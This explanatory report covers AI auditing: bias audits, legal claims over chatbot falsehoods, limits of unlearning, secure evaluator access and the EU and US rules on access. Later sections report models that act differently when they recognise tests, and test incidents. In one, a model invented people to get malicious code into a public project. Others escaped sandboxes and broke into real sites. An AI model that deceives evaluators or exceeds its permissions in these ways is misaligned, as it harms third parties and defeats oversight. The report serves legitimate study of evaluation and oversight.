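*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

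| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 → 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% → 17.0% | 12.1% → 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% → 4.1% | 9.9% → 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% → 1.5% | 6.2% → 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested → 31.4% | Not tested → 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested → 22.5% | Not tested → 6.6% |

The response to Gender Shades is some of the best evidence that a black-box audit can lead owners to correct their models. All three companies it named improved their models within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their updates. Overall error rates fell too, so the models did not improve for darker-skinned women by getting worse for other people.

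Amazon and Kairos are a weaker comparison than the table suggests, because nobody tested them in 2017. They might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose them at random, adding Amazon because police forces used its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. With only three named companies, the study can't separate the effect of being named from the effects of press coverage and competition.

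The companies could not have trained on the test photographs, because the researchers had not yet shared them. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The repeat audit found an error rate of 16.97%. An owner's announcement that it has fixed a fault is therefore no substitute for repeating the original test.

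A public audit may also improve only what it measures. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest accuracy gaps between groups in gender classification, the task outsiders had publicly audited. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019, many still had large racial gaps in a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Even a successful correction can harm other people. IBM responded to the criticism by building a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr users' photographs without their consent.

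Sometimes an owner withdraws a system instead of improving it. Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a picture to show in a preview, and outside researchers and Twitter's own staff confirmed that it favoured white faces. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most previews. Twitter could show the whole picture instead, but the owner of a chatbot has no such easy substitute.

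### Claiming a right to accurate personal data

If a model makes false statements about someone, that person may have a legal claim. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data about them erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organisation has processed it unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Someone who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to a regulator, which can order a change or impose a fine.

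noyb, a non-profit in Vienna that brings data protection cases, has used these rules against OpenAI twice. The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date but could block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

The second complaint concerned a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and number of sons. He wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian regulator. In the complaint, noyb asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the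 model to give accurate results about him.

Neither complaint has produced a decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead, and OpenAI opened an Irish office in 2023. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the first complaint moved from Austria to Ireland, where a complaint-handling unit took it up in January 2025. noyb listed it as pending in October 2026. The Irish regulator also took the lead on Holmen's complaint, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

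ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer tells the false story when someone asks about Holmen. noyb argues that the false information may still be inside the system, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. An outsider can't check this, and a version of the model that answers without searching might still make the same mistake.

OpenAI warns users that answers may be wrong. A task force of European data protection regulators concluded in 2024 that such warnings help people interpret ChatGPT's output but are not enough to meet the accuracy rule, as ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports. The task force described its views as preliminary, so the main legal question remains open. If the rule requires accurate answers about everyone, it may require something that no owner of a language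 model can currently guarantee.

### Why one fact is hard to delete

A company can correct a customer database by finding the person's record and changing it. A language model has no such record, because each fact depends on many weights that also contribute to many other facts.

Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 1. It multiplies each weight by its own activation and adds the results to get a score for "went to prison".

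| Person | Went to prison? | Activations | Score with weights (3, 1) | With weights (0, 1) | With weights (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Boris | Yes | (0.8, 0.6) | 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Carl | No | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The model wrongly gives Anna a high score. Setting the first weight to 0 corrects this, but the model then gets Boris wrong. Raising the second weight to 5 restores Boris's score but creates a false accusation against Carl. A real model has billions of weights, which give it more room to avoid such conflicts, but it also has far more people and facts to get right.

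The most thorough remedy is to remove every document that makes the false claim from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This is far too expensive to do for each complaint. It also might not help Holmen, because ChatGPT probably invented the story and there may be no document to remove. heise online describes another case, in which ChatGPT mistakenly attributed crimes to a court reporter who had covered them, even though his articles could all have been accurate.

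Researchers have also tried to remove facts by adjusting a trained model's weights, which takes less computation than retraining it from scratch. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested some of these methods on GPT-J, a small open model. They could still recover a "deleted" fact 38% of the time, for example by examining the model's intermediate computations. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) examined methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. The treated models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. Storing their weights less precisely, a common way to reduce running costs, raised this to 83%, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

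A filter avoids these problems because the owner can add it quickly, apply it to several models and remove it if it causes trouble. But a filter can rarely separate a false statement about someone from a true one. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped to expose. Blocking his name stops the false story, but it also stops ChatGPT from describing what he really did or discussing anyone else called Brian Hood.

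A filter may be an acceptable remedy for someone like Holmen, who has no public role that people need to read about, but it is a poor one for a politician, a business or anyone who wants the model to give the right answer.

### Suing over false statements

A defamation claim seeks compensation for damage to a person's or company's reputation. In the United States, a public figure must also show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This test is hard to apply to a model's answer that no employee wrote or read.

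OpenAI won the first known American case to reach a decision. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled against Walters, partly because the journalist had not believed the information, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The Daily Record (2025) adds that the judge found too little evidence of fault or of harm to Walters's reputation, and that as of November 2025 no plaintiff had yet won such a case.

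American courts have since let other claims go further. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for more than $15 million over its chatbots' false accusations of sexual assault and links to white supremacy, according to the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026). In July 2026, Google lost its bid to have the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable.

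A false statement can return after a complaint, as happened with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because an Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company wants more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026. Google said that it had acted quickly to fix the error, but PPC Land reports that a search for complaints about the company still produced a similar false statement in November 2025. Google generates these summaries from the search terms and the pages it finds, so correcting the summary for one search may not correct it for another.

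James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, brought the other case. He alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. In October, he filed a new version alleging that false statements had continued until late September, long after he told Google about them. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that Google had not yet responded in court and that nobody has proved the claims. His case illustrates why it can be worth reporting an error privately even if the owner ignores the report, since the report may later help to show that the owner knew.

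A German court has gone further than the American ones. In June 2026, a court in Munich ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words, which makes the company liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google disputes the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). If the ruling stands, owners will find it harder to defend themselves by pointing to the web pages that a model has summarised.

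The threat of more claims gives an owner a reason to change a model, but paying compensation doesn't change it. A settlement can address the model's behavior more directly. Starbuck dropped an earlier suit against Meta in August 2025 after they agreed to work together on reducing political bias and false content. The agreement gave him a chance to influence how Meta's AI answers everyone, including people who disagree with him about what counts as bias.

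### Orders from regulators

Regulators can act for many people at once and have obtained changes faster than courts have. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

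The Irish regulator has also obtained changes without a fine. In June 2024, it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the models' output. In August 2024, the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. In February 2026, the regulator opened another inquiry into X, this time over sexualised images made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

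Most of these changes concerned how owners collect data and deal with users. None required an owner to correct a particular false statement in a model's weights.

Penalties have been less durable. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The court ruled on a jurisdictional dispute and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT in 2023 in response to the ban.

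A regulator can also remove a whole model or service. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built with users' photographs without proper consent. Italy has banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for failing to engage with the GDPR's requirements. Removal is technically simpler than correcting one fact, but it deprives every user of the service, so a regulator could hardly justify it for a single wrong date of birth.

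The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a wider range of measures for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request three kinds of action where "necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with the Act's duties for owners of these models, such as keeping technical documentation
- measures to reduce a risk, if an inspection under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU
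- restrictions on the model's availability, its withdrawal from the market or its recall.

The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the owner. If the owner of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Although the Article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine an owner up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

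These powers took effect in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well they work. They leave the choice of repair largely open, so an owner might satisfy the Commission with a filter. They also give individuals no right to demand that the Commission act. The second measure addresses systemic risks, which are large-scale harms linked to the most capable models, so it is unsuited to a false statement about one person.

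The charity can send the owner the official income limit, the model's version and the share of test answers that were wrong. If nothing changes, it can publish a comparison of several owners' models. A data protection or defamation claim is unlikely to help, because the mistake concerns a benefit rule rather than a person. The mistake is also far too small to justify a recall. If the owner corrects the model, people who use it elsewhere should also get the right figure.

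## Lending deeper access without losing the model

Access that helps auditors find hidden faults could also let someone copy the weights, learn how the owner trained the model, or find ways around its safeguards. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An owner can't take back a model that strangers have downloaded, so most proposals now try to let auditors use the weights without holding a copy.

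### What an owner could lose

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the risks of such access. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its matrix rates each kind of access by how much it would help an attacker. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means the access helps only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the matrix lists no risk.

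| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or activations | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
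| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change the model is the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could remove its safety training or plant a backdoor. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after an audit make every other risk worse.

The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. None of the incidents they cite involves an auditor stealing a closed frontier model. The high rating for asking questions matters less than it seems, because any paying customer can already look for ways around the safeguards.

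### Running the auditor's code beside the model

With a restricted interface, the weights stay on the owner's servers and the auditor sends a program to run there. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an outsider run any process on a model without copying its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric already works similarly for open models.

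Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can tell a test from a real conversation. The auditor writes a program, tries it on an open model, and sends it to the owner with 1,000 labelled prompts. The owner's software checks that the program uses only permitted operations, then runs it alongside the model. The program trains a classifier on the model's activations and returns one number, the share of new prompts that the classifier sorted correctly.

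That number reveals almost nothing about the weights, but a dishonest program could hide pieces of them in its results. The owner can make this very slow by limiting how much data leaves the server. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes. At 10 megabytes a day, copying it would take about 190 years.

The limit also restricts honest auditors. If a layer produces 10,000 activations per token, at two bytes each, its activations for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens come to 10 gigabytes. Sending them out would take nearly three years, so the auditor has to analyse them on the owner's server. The limit doesn't protect small secrets either, because a confidential system prompt fits easily into one day's allowance.

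The auditor also needs to keep its test prompts secret, because an owner that sees them could train the model to pass the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* that a good evaluation needs privacy on both sides, and that current methods protect evaluators poorly.

### Sealing both sides' secrets in hardware

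Some auditors use a secure enclave, a piece of sealed hardware, to certify which program ran. The enclave can also hide the prompts from the owner and the weights from the auditor, because it shields its memory from everyone, including the people who operate the server.

The owner and the auditor first agree on the program that will run the test. The enclave loads the program and issues a signed certificate containing a hash of the software. Each side checks the hash before releasing its decryption key, the owner's for the weights and the auditor's for the prompts. The model runs on the prompts inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

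Those results can still leak information, and so can the hardware. A side-channel attack infers secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. Tlaie and Farrell consider such attacks a threat mainly from the best-resourced state hackers. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, also lists attacks on the enclave's memory. Its certificates let users reject a version of the software once someone finds a flaw in it.

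An enclave doesn't by itself prove that the owner loaded the same model it sells. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a digital signature or a code computed from the model before the test begins. They also discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, but consider it far from ready for modern language models.

### Working on the owner's premises

For an on-site audit, the auditor sends people with a test plan to work on the owner's computers. They leave with only the notes and results the owner has agreed to release. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this arrangement for security because the owner keeps control of the weights and training data.

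Evaluators can still remember what they saw, and Charnock and colleagues warn that those who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The researchers point to precautions from other industries, such as background checks, escorts, document rooms and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks. Auditors also sign confidentiality agreements, which Tlaie and Farrell say should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. If the owner decides which notes auditors may take with them, the contract needs to stop it from withholding findings merely because they are embarrassing.

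Audits across borders are harder to arrange. Governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that could send neutral inspectors.

### Staged permissions and logs

An owner can also grant access in stages. For each test, the auditor explains what access is needed and receives an account that permits only that test. An auditor might start by questioning the model, ask to fine-tune it if the answers look suspicious, and ask for its activations only if doubts remain. The charity's complaint about an out-of-date income limit would need only the first stage.

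Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, logs of every session and a duty to delete data afterwards. Logs help the owner trace a leak, but they can't undo one. They may also show the owner how the auditor works, which matters if the auditor plans to reuse the same tests.

### What owners have tried

The most advanced enclave trial on a closed model took place at Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI (a research institute for AI auditing) and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

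This shows that an owner can run a commercial model in an enclave for outsiders. But Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, and the published accounts describe testing it with prompts, not examining its internals. An earlier pilot by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenMined used an open model in place of Anthropic's own, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations to inform future voluntary standards.

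The policy group Pour Demain tested deeper access in an enclave by running software for studying activations on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight graphics chips. Tinfoil (2026), whose product the group used, reports that the work took 33% to 38% longer in the enclave, compared with 5% to 7% longer for ordinary use of a model. A year earlier, Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Size is therefore no longer a convincing reason to refuse such access, though a trial on an open model can't show that an owner would trust the arrangement with its own secrets.

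Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The nearest example was Anthropic's limited trial of feature steering in 2024.

Owners have shared their safeguards more readily. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, with the filters' scores and design details. OpenAI describes its work with UK AISI on biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as a continuing collaboration rather than a check tied to one launch. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the arrangements voluntary.

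### Three levels of access

An auditor given the model's weights for two days without documentation may learn less than one who can only query the model but has a month and the owner's test results. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate dimensions.

They combine these into three levels and match each to a phrase in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

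| Level and wording in the Code | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Questions before release, with the full reasoning visible and the filters off; versions without safety training | System prompt; topics in the training data; how the filters work; statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | AL1 plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | AL1 plus tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
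| AL3, "more innovative" | AL2 plus activations, gradients, logits, custom training objectives and the filters themselves | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 when a release depends on the results. They think owners could provide AL2 today. The match with the Code is their interpretation, and they based the levels on public information, so owners may already give some evaluators more access.

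Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels but place the system prompt and the model's full reasoning in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. Because the labels are used differently, an auditor should get a list of what the owner will provide, not just the name of a level.

### How much time auditors get

The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. That is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious faults, but rarely long enough to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. However, a longer audit can delay the release, and the owner may change the model in the meantime.

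Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer. To estimate this to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, an auditor who sees only answers needs a sample of about:

n = 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.02² ≈ 1,010

An auditor who can see the probability of that word needs only one request. But faster measurement doesn't help an auditor who hasn't yet thought of the right test. Extra documents don't always replace deeper access to the model. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to remain very hard to find through questions alone, even for an auditor who has the whole training dataset.

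### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that outside evaluators need to see a model's internals because models increasingly recognise tests. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's written reasoning, which an ordinary customer can't do. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed statements about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such statements.

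Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough, because the model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's tools for reading activations found signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned being tested at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to the model's activations and full reasoning, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. If an owner's staff can suppress a model's awareness of tests by steering its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. The owner could refuse equivalent access only by showing that evaluators don't need it or can do equally good work another way.

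Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it has an interest in getting more access. Still, Anthropic's result is a good reason to grant that access, because outsiders who can't see a model's activations can't repeat or check the measurement.

Outsiders may also be working with older models. The forum post *Model access for third-parties*, from mid-2026, guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best ones inside the companies. It attributes the expected lag mainly to models that owners never release or release late, and then to safeguards that don't apply to staff, high prices and a lack of fine-tuning. The same lag would matter more if progress sped up, because each month would bring a larger improvement.

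The estimate is a guess. The author also thought it possible, though unlikely, that the public would never get another generation of models, but OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

Evaluators' access varies as well. According to comments on the post, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, test GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Apollo Research did not have a version of Claude Fable without the filters on AI research. A commenter familiar with METR's work adds that METR's agreement with a model's owner partly determines what METR can publish about its access, so outsiders may not know how much evaluators' access differs.

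### The owners' conditions

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, starts from the opposite presumption to Apollo Research's. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It also says assessors should show that they can protect confidential information before they receive it. The Forum values outside tests as a supplement to the owner's work, and warns that repeating an internal test may be infeasible if it would expose company secrets.

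Under the Forum's approach, an auditor has to justify each request, while under Apollo Research's, the owner has to justify each refusal. An auditor may not know which internal tools or results exist, so it can't easily explain why it needs them. This favours Apollo Research's approach for the most serious risks, provided the auditor can meet the Forum's security conditions.

Two incidents in July 2026 strengthened the owners' case for such conditions. UK AISI was testing whether models could break into a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full abilities, it had given them internet access and turned off the owners' filters against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

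In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

The other incident happened at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Its test was supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

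Neither incident involved stolen weights or required white-box access. AL1, the lowest access level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, includes the ability to switch off filters, so even that level can be dangerous if the auditor doesn't contain the model. An enclave that hides the weights wouldn't prevent this if the model inside could still use the internet.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides when a test must stop. It said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. UK AISI decided to require a specific reason for any internet access and to monitor tests as they run. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

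## Who is entitled to access

Most outsiders who have seen inside a closed model did so because its owner agreed. An outsider has a right of access only if the owner must cooperate and somebody can penalise it for refusing. At the end of 2026, the European Commission has the strongest such right. Auditors in Illinois will get a narrower one in 2028. Some customers can demand documents, and independent researchers can demand very little.

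### The European Commission

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It normally starts by asking an owner for documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. The Commission can fine an owner that doesn't respond or sends incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the system, because without reliable information the office can't tell whether an owner is meeting its obligations.

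The next step is to examine the model itself, for which the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds. Either the owner's information is not enough to show whether the owner complies with the Act, or the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also discuss internal tests and safeguards with the owner before requesting access. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

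Article 92 mentions access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", but leaves unclear how much an owner has to open. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) resolves most of this uncertainty. It allows the European Commission to ask for the weights, the source code, internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for permission to inspect and modify the system while using it. The access can match or exceed what the owner gives its own employees. The Commission is entitled to much more access than outside evaluators have so far obtained by agreement.

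The regulation also addresses ways an owner could formally comply while obstructing the test. The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes for API access, because an owner might provide an API so slow that a large test would take months. It can also make the owner switch off logs of the evaluators' questions, which the owner might otherwise use to work out what they are looking for.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights just to check whether an owner had published a required document. It can also send independent experts in its place, chosen through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. The experts must keep the owner's secrets and have adequate security, and the owner can object to an expert who fails the Act's criteria.

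An owner that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that refuses a corrective measure under Article 93, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission must give the owner at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep the model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the owner appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

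### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect, the AI Office sent owners its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model owners in the EU. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found the questions less simple than the heading suggested. Owners of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received them.

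In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links these requests to two incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

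All of these steps were requests for information, not demands for access to a model. They could lead to such a demand, because insufficient information is a ground for an evaluation under Article 92. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned recall as a possibility in extreme cases.

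An owner might argue that the Act doesn't cover a model still being tested. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about a model that escapes during testing. The Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly concern those that an owner places on the EU market, which a model under test may not have reached. However, Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, the right of access is most secure for models already on the market, although some of the most serious recent incidents happened during testing.

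### The United States government

The federal government relies on owners' consent. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, owners may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. The government has not published the framework behind the order, so outsiders can't tell what its testers can see or what they do with a worrying result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, tests advanced models under agreements with their owners, including those of 5 May 2026. An owner that declines faces no fine like the one under Article 92.

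Voluntary access can still be deep, and an owner that expects to stay on good terms with the government has a reason to offer it. But it is weaker when the two sides disagree, because CAISI has to persuade an owner to allow a test that the owner considers unnecessary or embarrassing, whereas the Commission can insist on it.

### Auditors that owners must hire

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

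The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Because the computing threshold doesn't measure a model's ability, a company that learns to train a strong model with less computing power could fall outside the law.

From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency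 management agency also receive the redacted copy.

An auditor with these rights may learn much more about the company than about the model. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework and reports. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. But the company writes the framework and chooses its own danger thresholds. Suppose it promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, but the test is poor. The company would still pass on that point if the auditor confirmed that it ran the test as promised. The Act doesn't mention access to weights or activations, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue that they were "reasonably necessary".

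The penalty for failing to have an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. The list of violations doesn't expressly include withholding a document from the auditor, although the Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires.

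Two other states, California and Virginia, have started with measures on auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, describes two new California measures. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 tells a state commission to study how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, none of these measures requires an owner to give auditors access. California's register could narrow access if its definition of an audit were broad enough to cover tests that a university team or a journalist runs without the owner's involvement.

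### Auditors that owners have promised to admit

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but owners can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. Exceptions include cases where a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or where the owner has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. An evaluator can't use the Code to demand access, because the owner decides whom to appoint. An owner that doesn't sign has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

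The AI Office is now considering embedded evaluations, a much closer arrangement in which outsiders work inside the company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's to its internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027. Its open questions include whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally, how long an owner may delay publication of the findings, and whether evaluators may publish a list of the access that the owner refused. Such a list would reveal none of the owner's secrets and would help readers judge how far to trust the result.

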